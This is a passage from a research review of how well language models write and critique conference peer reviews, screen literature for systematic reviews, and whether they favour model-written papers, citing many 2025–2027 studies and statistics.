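The largest test of model-written reviews on live submissions was the AAAI-26 pilot, which Biswas and colleagues built and evaluated. It used GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The system first converted each PDF to plain text with the equations written out as code, because GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

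- **Story:** whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher could follow the paper.
- **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics supported the claims.
- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs and algorithms held up.
- **Significance:** how the work compared with published research.

GPT-5 could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Another model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

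Each of the 22,977 reviews cost less than $1, and OpenAI donated credits to cover them. Language models are known to invent references, but these reviews contained almost none. In 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the team found one faulty citation, which gave the wrong venue for a real paper.

AAAI then asked authors and committee members to rate the model's reviews and the human ones, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The model's reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead was for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise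 minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors of their own (0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

These differences are hard to interpret precisely. Taking part was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the model. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of the model's. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, this alone would make the human reviews look worse in the combined figures. Authors also favoured the model's reviews more strongly than committee members did.

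When asked directly, 53.9% of respondents called the model's reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes an anonymous survey at the conference that will cover the reviews' factual accuracy as well as their usefulness, but it gives no results.

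### Why readers may prefer a review that misjudges a paper

In the AAAI survey's written comments, the most common complaint was that the model judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also frequent complaints. People still preferred the model's reviews on most criteria.

Most of the criteria concern things readers can check in the review itself. An author told of a sign error in an equation can confirm it within minutes and will be grateful. Authors are poor judges of whether their own paper matters, which depends on the rest of the field. A review with twenty correct small points and one wrong opinion about the paper's importance can therefore get high ratings on most questions. Such a review helps an author revise the paper but is much less useful to an area chair deciding whether to accept it.

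Researchers whose papers AAAI rejected in the first phase also got the survey, together with the decision. Only the human reviews had scored their papers, so some of these researchers probably rated the human reviews lower.

Detail can also make a review look better than it is. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 rate reviews on a scale from 1 to 7, and for the ICLR papers it gave Qwen3-VL's reviews an average of 5.8 and human reviews 3.5. Yet Qwen3-VL scored accepted and rejected papers almost identically. GPT-5 gave its own reviews 6.7, though that rating may also reflect bias towards its own work. When a study relies on a model to judge overall review quality, the ratings may therefore reflect how thorough a review looks more than how sound its judgement is.

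AAAI's system may have made significance harder to judge because its instructions to GPT-5 were to disregard preprints and other work that had not passed peer review. This keeps unreliable papers out of the comparison, but AI researchers often post results months before publication, so the model could have overlooked closely competing papers.

### When a model comments on a person's review

In a trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to comment on people's reviews. They randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive comments. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, two copies of the model independently looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Further steps merged their comments, removed inaccurate or petty ones and formatted the rest. The system posted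 the result only if it passed automated tests, and only the reviewer and the organisers could see it.

The system posted comments on 18,946 reviews. About 27% of the recipients revised their text, but so did 9.4% of reviewers in the control group, so the comments probably led only about 17% of recipients to make changes. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These 100 came from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the average recipient.

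Some of the revisions were superficial. One reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method only on classification. The model suggested two questions to ask about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The revised comment is easier for an author to answer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer thought any harder about the paper.

The trial had little effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for comments and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues found a similar result in ICML's 2026 experiment, which compared a policy that banned language models with one that allowed limited use. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews written under the policy that allowed limited use were 5.5–7% longer,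 and area chairs rated them 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because of the extra length. Many reviewers under the ban used a model anyway, so the experiment probably understates the effect of using one. Still, neither trial suggests that this kind of help makes reviewers noticeably more generous or severe.

### Finding planted errors

Planting errors avoids some of the problems with human opinion, because the researchers know what is wrong with the paper. Biswas and colleagues had a model introduce 783 flaws into 120 papers from AAAI's previous conference, one flaw per copy, and ran the AAAI-26 system on each copy. They also tried a single prompt without the system's separate stages. Two people checked a sample of 35 flaws, and the last column shows how many both considered serious enough for a reviewer to mention.

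| Type of flaw | Single prompt found | AAAI-26 system found | Serious, according to both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The system did worst on significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. But the checkers thought that most of the significance flaws in their sample were not worth mentioning, so missing some of them may have been reasonable. The system's significance stage had identified 53.3% of these flaws, but the system left some of them out of the final review.

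In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle slips to blatant contradictions, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. When simply asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A prompt of nearly a thousand lines, which spelled out what to check, raised Claude's figure to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot with a one-line request may therefore get a far worse review than the same model could write with detailed instructions.

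All the models were weak at noticing when a paper misreported its sources. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found about a fifth of these errors. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, never opened a cited paper. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, has to read the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the errors. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models already knew more of that literature.

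In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. A model can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but it can notice an omission only if it knows what the paper should contain.

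The table compares the best result in each test with some results from older or smaller models. It includes *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested a small model, trained for reviewing, on 115 papers that each contained one reasoning error.

| Test | Papers | Model or system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
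| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical, several models | 70.6% |
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | GPT-5 in the AAAI-26 system | 63.9% |
| *ProReviewer* | Not comparable by field | Specialised model with 8 billion parameters | 27% |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 12.1% |

Alharbi's two models found 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3%. Results like these don't show what the best current models can do. Those models would probably do better than even the top rows, which come from models available by mid-2026.

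The percentages also depend on how hard the inserted errors were to find. General-purpose models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one. In most of these tests, a model also proposed the errors, and it may have tended to propose the kinds that other models detect.

Different models miss different errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. All of Litvak's systems together found 93 of 100, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. An area chair who wants a second automated review should therefore use a different model, though this will also add false alarms.

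### False alarms and real errors

A model could find every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so a detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. Litvak didn't count them. Zubeldia and colleagues ran each system on unaltered papers and checked its objections. For most systems, less than 10% of these objections were clearly false. This figure doesn't measure how often a system objects to a sound passage.

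Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Of those raised by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to decide which objections were false, so these figures depend on that checker's accuracy and may favour Skepthical over its rivals.

Users of a public version of OpenAIReview that ran Claude Opus 4.6 voted positively on 407 comments and negatively on 283. Nguyen and colleagues attributed 38.5% of the negative votes to false alarms and another 17.3% to trivial points. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so their opinion of the rest is unknown.

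Tests on real errors are rarer. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them with a single request per paper. The study concludes that the preprint server arXiv could have caught these errors by running such a check on every submission. It probably could have, but it would also have had to deal with false alarms on sound papers, and results on retracted papers don't show how many there would be.

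There are no good human figures to compare with these detection rates. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find some of the flaws. The human reviewers may have missed flaws because they didn't check, had little time, or were concentrating on whether the paper was worth publishing. A fair comparison would give people and current models the same altered papers and count the errors found and the false alarms.

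## How reliably do language models screen the literature?

A language model that screens literature determines which papers people read, so its mistakes are harder to notice than those it makes when reviewing a conference paper that people will also read. Screening is easier to evaluate than peer review, however, because researchers can compare the model's selections with the studies included in a finished systematic review.

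### From the search to the data

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes how a medical review team works. The team first writes a protocol, which sets the question and the inclusion criteria before anyone sees the results. For a blood pressure drug, the criteria might require a randomised trial in adults that compared the drug with a placebo. After the search, the team applies these criteria to titles and abstracts, then to the full text of the remaining papers. It extracts data, such as the number of participants and the size of the effect, from each study that qualifies. Finally, it assesses how well each study was done and combines the results statistically.

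The whole process often takes more than a year, much of it spent on screening, and people make mistakes throughout. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, though most are minor.

Screeners exclude the most records at the title and abstract check, when they have the least information. An abstract may omit the measurement that makes a study eligible, so a careful screener keeps doubtful records for the full-text check.

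### What a missed paper costs

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and a model screens the records with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Model excludes | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 84% of the 980 records the model keeps are irrelevant, but at a minute per abstract, a person could recheck all 980 in about 16 hours. Screening all 10,000 records would take 167 hours.

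The 10 lost studies are a bigger problem because nobody looks at them again. A spot check would probably miss them too, since a random sample of 500 excluded records would include none of the 10 more than half the time. If the model missed studies at random, the review's combined result would probably change little, but the result could be skewed if the model tended to miss a particular kind, such as small trials with oddly worded abstracts.

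Researchers can reduce such losses by telling the model to keep any record it is unsure about. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful content from language models, gave GPT-4 Turbo this instruction for screening 3,087 records, and people settled the borderline cases. If a similar instruction raised sensitivity to 99% and lowered specificity to 80% in the example above, the model would pass 2,158 records and miss only 2 relevant ones. For most reviews, saving eight studies would justify rereading another thousand or so abstracts.

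### How models compare with people

One of the largest comparisons is *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025. It tested otto-SR, a workflow in which GPT-4.1 screens the records, on 32,357 records from five reviews. Screening decisions were scored against those the original reviewers made after reading the full texts. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. At these sensitivities, otto-SR would miss about 7 of every 200 relevant records, and the researchers would miss about 37.

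The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous systematic reviews. Cao, who presented the study in May 2026, reported that otto-SR processed 146,276 records in two days and estimated that the same work would otherwise take 12 person-years. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and in the median review it wrongly excluded none. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original reviews. After people checked the output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another lost one, so the choice of studies can change a medical conclusion.

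The Cochrane result also suggests that published reviews are an imperfect reference standard. If the original authors overlooked an eligible study and a model includes it, the comparison counts the model's correct decision as an error.

Measured sensitivity also depends on which stage of human screening supplies the reference standard. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* used GPT-4o to screen 11,939 records, plus those from two later updates, for a review of treatments for anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. GPT-4o kept every study that ended up in the review, but its sensitivity ranged from 58% to 100% when measured against the records that people had kept after reading only titles and abstracts. People later rejected the records it had missed.

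Other evaluations are less favourable. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a blinded two-year evaluation, compared AI systems with human decisions on 20,594 titles and abstracts and reports a "practical sensitivity" of 89–98% and a specificity of 68–89%. On 2,066 full texts, sensitivity was at least 99%, which suggests that abstracts are hard to screen largely because they contain so little information. *Human, AI, or Both?* (2026) found that AI-assisted screening was less sensitive than screening by two people, the opposite of the otto-SR result. The conflict could be due to differences in the tools, reviews or reference standards. Screening by two people has an advantage if the reference standard is also based on two people's decisions.

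Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether people could read only the top-ranked abstracts. GPT-5 and ASReview, a specialised screening program, ranked abstracts from Cochrane reviews by likely relevance. Both gave too low a rank to some studies that the reviews had included, and the researchers concluded that people still need to review every abstract. This is a demanding standard, since people miss many studies even when they read them all.

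### Reading the figures

Some results are less precise than they look because few studies were eligible. Yesil Science's *AI screens 200,000 medical papers for pennies* (2026) summarises a preprint by Dobin and colleagues on ScreenAgent, which processed 201,064 records for $855.91. In the validation set, it found 43 of 44 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 97.7%, but with so few studies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to almost 100%. Tests on two published reviews gave 95.9% and 97.4%, which makes the high figure more credible.

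Precision, the share of kept records that are relevant, depends on how common relevant records are in the test set. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* first tried six models on a balanced set of 800 records from Cochrane reviews. The highest precision was 92.7%, and the highest sensitivity was 100%, compared with 77.5% for people. Relevant records are much rarer in real searches, which lowers precision. The model in the worked example has a precision of 16%, but it would reach 90% if half the records were relevant. The researchers then validated their best combinations of models and prompts on 119,695 records from repeated searches, a much more realistic test.

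Prompts and models also make a large difference. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models and found an average sensitivity of 83.6% and specificity of just 36.6%. Larger models did better, as did prompts that included the review's selection criteria. Current models would probably do better still. The study used reviews published after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have learned the answers. Tests on older reviews may overstate performance because the models may have seen those reviews in training. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare the problem to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper.

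### Does this carry over to AI safety?

Nearly all of this evidence is medical. Comparing an abstract with written criteria is a fairly general skill, so a model that does it well for drug trials should often do it well for AI papers. The search and the criteria are harder to transfer.

Medical teams can search databases that cover most published trials, but AI safety has no equivalent. *An Alignment Journal*, a proposal for a new journal, describes a literature that includes preprints, organisations' technical reports and posts on the Alignment Forum, with very uneven expert feedback. A screener can't recover a forum post or system card that the search never returned. If a search finds 70% of the relevant work and a model keeps 95% of that, the review includes only 66.5% of the relevant work. The model's sensitivity is still 95% because it is measured only on the records the search found.

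Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. They call the definitions their "main design decision", and they put aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems under safety but discrimination under AI ethics. The screening prompt in *Guardians and Offenders*, however, includes biased language under safety. A paper on racial bias in chatbots could therefore be relevant under the second definition but not the first, even if the model applied both perfectly.

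Silva and Oduro aimed to count papers, so false positives matter more in their study than in a systematic review. The models labelled 2,182 papers, about 3% of the total, as safety research. If they mislabelled only 1% of the papers that were not safety research, about 670 of the 2,182 would be false positives.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of safety research on languages with little training data, provides a small direct test. The researchers collected about 1,300 papers after removing duplicates, and a keyword filter cut these to 242. Claude Sonnet then selected 70, and the researchers kept 50 of them. They also checked the papers Claude had excluded and found none of them useful.

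The result is encouraging, but the authors made the final judgements themselves and may have been influenced by knowing Claude's decisions. Claude also never saw the roughly one thousand papers that the keyword filter removed. In a field with unsettled terminology, a simple keyword filter may well miss more relevant papers than a good model would.

### Digests that score safety papers

Some people now follow AI safety research through automated lists. The website *The Guardrail* collects new arXiv papers every day. Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each paper is relevant to AI safety, sorts it into one of ten areas and summarises its abstract in a sentence or two. The site also publishes a weekly top ten. In one week in May 2026, that list left out more than 99% of the 2,591 papers covered.

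In The Guardrail's *Weekly Digest* (2026) for the week ending 1 February, the top paper scored 9 out of 10 overall, with 9 for significance, 9 for novelty and 8 for quality. A model probably assigns these scores, since one person could hardly grade hundreds of papers a week, but the digest's maker doesn't state whether it does. The announcement lists relevance, categories and summaries as the model's tasks, and describes the top ten separately as an "Editor's Choice". It also says that the "LLM judge isn't perfect".

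The scores are hard to interpret. The papers ranked second to fifth all received 9 for significance, 8 for novelty and 8 for quality, yet the second scored 9 overall and the other three scored 8. Whether a person or a model assigned them, such scores are little help in deciding which of these papers to read first.

Corm's *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it confidently classed as AI safety. Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and computing requirements, but Corm advises readers not to rely much on the scores. That advice seems wise, because authors and committee members at AAAI-26 complained most about the reviewing model's judgement of novelty and significance.

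Corm also acknowledges that the method favours work related to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and anything else not on arXiv. Requiring confidence keeps out irrelevant papers but also loses borderline ones, whereas a systematic review needs to keep borderline papers even if some irrelevant ones get in. The database is useful for finding a dataset or some papers on a technique, but it can't support a claim that nobody has studied a question.

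### What evidence-synthesis bodies recommend

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). Its first version appeared in September 2024, and a set of three papers replaced it in summer 2025. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, told a committee of the US National Academies in April 2026 that the team had since updated the papers twice and submitted them to a journal. Four evidence-synthesis organisations (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) backed RAISE in a joint statement in November 2025.

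Under that statement, researchers remain responsible for their work, including any use of AI. They must report that use in full, keep the AI under human oversight and be able to show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng gives "proceed with mitigations" as the current recommendation for every tool based on a language model. For screening, Thomas and Hair say this means testing the tool within the review itself, because good results elsewhere may not carry over.

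Flemyng also lists reasons not to use a tool, such as having no published validation in a relevant context or only the developer's own evidence of performance. The otto-SR figures come from its developers, so they wouldn't be enough on their own to justify using it.

There is no agreed standard for good enough performance. Cochrane's CESAR project, scheduled to run from March to November 2026, set its own thresholds for comparing AI tools with pairs of human screeners in about 15 review updates. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, explain that the project can add or drop tools as results come in. It drops a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The graduate-level researchers in the otto-SR study had a sensitivity of 81.7%, which would barely have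 met the 80% threshold.

The result of the second test depends on how many relevant studies there are. The project can keep a tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant studies, because its true sensitivity could plausibly be as high as 99%. It would drop a tool that finds 180 of 200, which has the same measured sensitivity of 90% but an upper limit of about 94%.

Anyone screening AI safety papers under RAISE would need a similar test on their own topic, because a validation on drug trials is hardly relevant to it. If 2% of the records are relevant, two people would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen records to find 20 relevant ones. Even if the model found all 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 83%.

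## Do language models favour papers written by language models?

In several tests, language models gave higher scores to papers written by language models, but it's much less clear that the higher scores were unfair. A model-written paper might score well because it is better, more fluent, or written in a style familiar to the model reviewing it. Only the last is favouritism in the strict sense. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing a paper's wording but not its content, or by asking people to judge the same papers without telling them who wrote them.

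### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference where models both wrote and reviewed papers. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and gave each paper's keywords to a research agent built on two DeepSeek models. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote a full paper in ICLR's format. This produced 100 pairs of papers on matching topics.

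The agent predicted its results instead of running the experiments. Li and colleagues capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper, so the agent couldn't win by inventing better numbers. Invented results would be fraud in a real submission, but a reviewer who sees only the text has little chance of noticing them.

A second agent played the reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the area chair. It scored papers from 1 to 10 and accepted those that averaged 6 or more. The table shows the results for three reviewing models. The last two columns leave out ties.

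| Reviewing model | Average, human papers | Average, model papers | Human paper scored higher | Model paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% of pairs | 47% of pairs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

The score gaps are small, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold. Gemini accepted 71% of the model-written papers and 47% of the human-written ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a smaller gap than GPT-5.5 even though DeepSeek models had written the papers, so leniency towards papers by related models can't be the main cause.

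To check whether the preference was justified, 13 people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model's paper, about 0.8 points on average, so this result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Suppose a reviewer makes random errors but has no preference for either kind of author. The pairs in which it most favours the model's paper will include many where it happened to overrate that paper or underrate the human one, so careful readers will often disagree with it. They would probably disagree just as often about the 15 pairs in which it most favours the human paper, which the annotators didn't see.

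The sample was also small, with 17 judgments favouring the human paper, 10 favouring the model's and 3 ties. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The check suggests that reviewing models overrate some model-written papers, but it can't show that the 100 model papers were worse on average than the 100 human ones. A random sample of pairs would have been a much better test.

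### How leniency can look like favouritism

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied real submissions instead. They analysed over 125,000 pairs of a paper and one of its reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Using the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues, they called a text model-assisted if the estimated share of model text exceeded 15%. People presumably did much of the work on most of these papers and reviews, unlike in the simulation. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 were:

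| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Model-assisted and unassisted papers both received higher scores in model-assisted reviews than in other reviews, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this figure.

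The same pattern can appear when no reviewer cares who wrote the paper. Suppose that all reviewers give strong papers a 6, but that people give weak papers a 3 and model-assisted reviewers give them a 4. Suppose also that half of the human papers are weak, compared with 80% of the model-assisted ones. The averages are then:

| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
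| Human paper | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Model-assisted paper | 3.6 | 4.4 | +0.8 |

Model-assisted papers gain an extra 0.3 points in this example only because more of them are weak, and only weak papers benefit from the leniency.

The ICLR data fit this explanation fairly well. Sharma and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the score from one randomly chosen human review, which they excluded from the comparison. In the weakest group, where that score was 3 or lower, model-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers. About 52% of the model-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with about 28% of the human papers. If model-assisted reviews were 0.45 points more lenient towards that group alone, they would therefore appear to favour model-assisted papers by about 0.11 points.

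A stricter comparison gave a similar result. Sharma and colleagues compared the model-assisted and human reviews of each of the 10,945 papers that had received both. Scores in the model-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher for model-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human papers. The difference between these gaps was 0.10 points, down from 0.38 in the looser comparison, and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.058 in a one-sided test). When they repeated the stricter comparison within groups of papers of similar quality, they found no significant favouritism in any group.

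A modest effect remains possible, because few papers counted as model-assisted, and only 29 were in the strongest group. A separate regression, which compared different papers with each other, found that model-assisted reviewers were about 0.5 points more lenient towards model-assisted papers of middling quality. But among the weakest papers, human reviewers scored the model-assisted ones about a point lower than the others, and model-assisted reviewers marked them down almost as much, which they would be unlikely to do if they favoured model text.

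The same illusion was stronger in reviews that GPT-4o wrote without human involvement. GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or 7, so its scores exceeded human scores most for the papers that humans rated lowest. Across all sampled ICLR 2025 papers, it seemed to favour model-assisted papers by an extra 0.63 points, but the figure was −0.04 among accepted papers.

Sharma and colleagues worried that ICML's 2026 policies, which paired authors and reviewers partly by their attitude to model use, would let in more weak model-assisted papers. ICML went on to accept papers at nearly the same rate under its two policies, but those rates don't show which papers it accepted.

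However, leniency towards weak papers can't explain the simulation's result. A lenient reviewer scores weak papers closer to strong ones, but not above them. The model's papers scored higher in the simulation, so either they were better, at least judging by their text, or the reviewing models favoured their writing style.

Not all models share this preference. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four older models rate 120 model-written economics papers and 1,100 published ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated the model-written papers about the same as, or slightly below, papers from the lowest quarter of 100 ranked journals. GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point above papers from the top quarter, on a six-point scale. These comparisons adjust for length, but the adjustment is shaky because the model-written papers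 averaged 1,427 words, while a typical published paper had more than 12,000.

### Fluency, confidence and length

Li and colleagues tested the effect of style by having a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had polished 40% of the text. That increase is about as large as the gaps between human and model papers in the simulation, so wording could account for much of them. But polishing may also make a paper easier to follow, which a reviewer can reasonably reward.

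Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tried to separate two aspects of style. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in several ways. One pair of versions imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native and non-native English writers, without adding grammatical errors. Another pair made the same claims with more or less confidence. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

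None of the six models significantly preferred the native-like version. When the researchers told three of them to put substantial weight on linguistic style, all three clearly favoured native-like English, so the experiment would probably have detected a strong preference. The result may not extend to papers with real language mistakes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary experimental evidence that human readers, by contrast, rate the same abstract lower when it is in non-native-like English.

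Confidence had a much larger effect. In the table, the remaining papers received the same score in both versions.

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% |

With a cutoff of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

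Most of this looks like a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident ones significantly above them. Hedging can also change what a sentence claims. In one sample rewrite, "preserving" the research content became "seeking to preserve" it, and a reviewer who treats that as a weaker claim isn't obviously biased. Still, careful authors may score lower for admitting uncertainty.

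The experiment also provides some evidence that models don't favour text simply because a model wrote it. Claude had rewritten the confident versions too, but four of the six models didn't score them significantly higher than the human originals. The evidence is weak because more than half of the sentences in each version were unchanged.

The findings on length conflict. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a study which found that, in many fields, ChatGPT's ratings of research were more closely related to text length and complexity than experts' ratings. But the model-written papers in the simulation were shorter than the human ones and scored higher. Longer papers often report more work, so a correlation with length doesn't show that a model rewards padding. A direct test would be to add text to a paper without adding content and see whether its score rises.

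### When authors declare that a model did the work

Since its 2027 conference, ICLR has required every paper to include a statement on how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) replaced only that statement in 150 of these submissions and collected 23,652 reviews from two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), three Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon) and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

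Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference to scores. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's scores, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A less extreme statement was that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the text while the authors checked each step. When asked only for a rating, Argon deducted 0.48 points for this and Sonnet deducted 0.19. Jev's scores also fell significantly, while the other three models showed no clear penalty.

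Even the smaller penalties could affect decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one model's rating. If a single accepted paper changed its declaration from no AI use to being an agent's work, its chance of rejection rose by 16 percentage points with Argon and 18 with Sonnet, on top of any change from simply reviewing it again.

Telling these reviewers that AI wrote a paper lowers its score, so any advantage of model-written papers must come from the text. This gives authors a reason to use models heavily and say little about it. Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts an agent's experiments should check the code and data instead of deducting points. That is good advice for reviewers who can do so, but a model that sees only a PDF can't, and it may be reasonable to trust experiments less if nobody takes responsibility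 for them. The statement that AI did everything was also the only declaration of AI use without a promise of responsibility, which may explain some of its penalty.

### Papers about risks and failures

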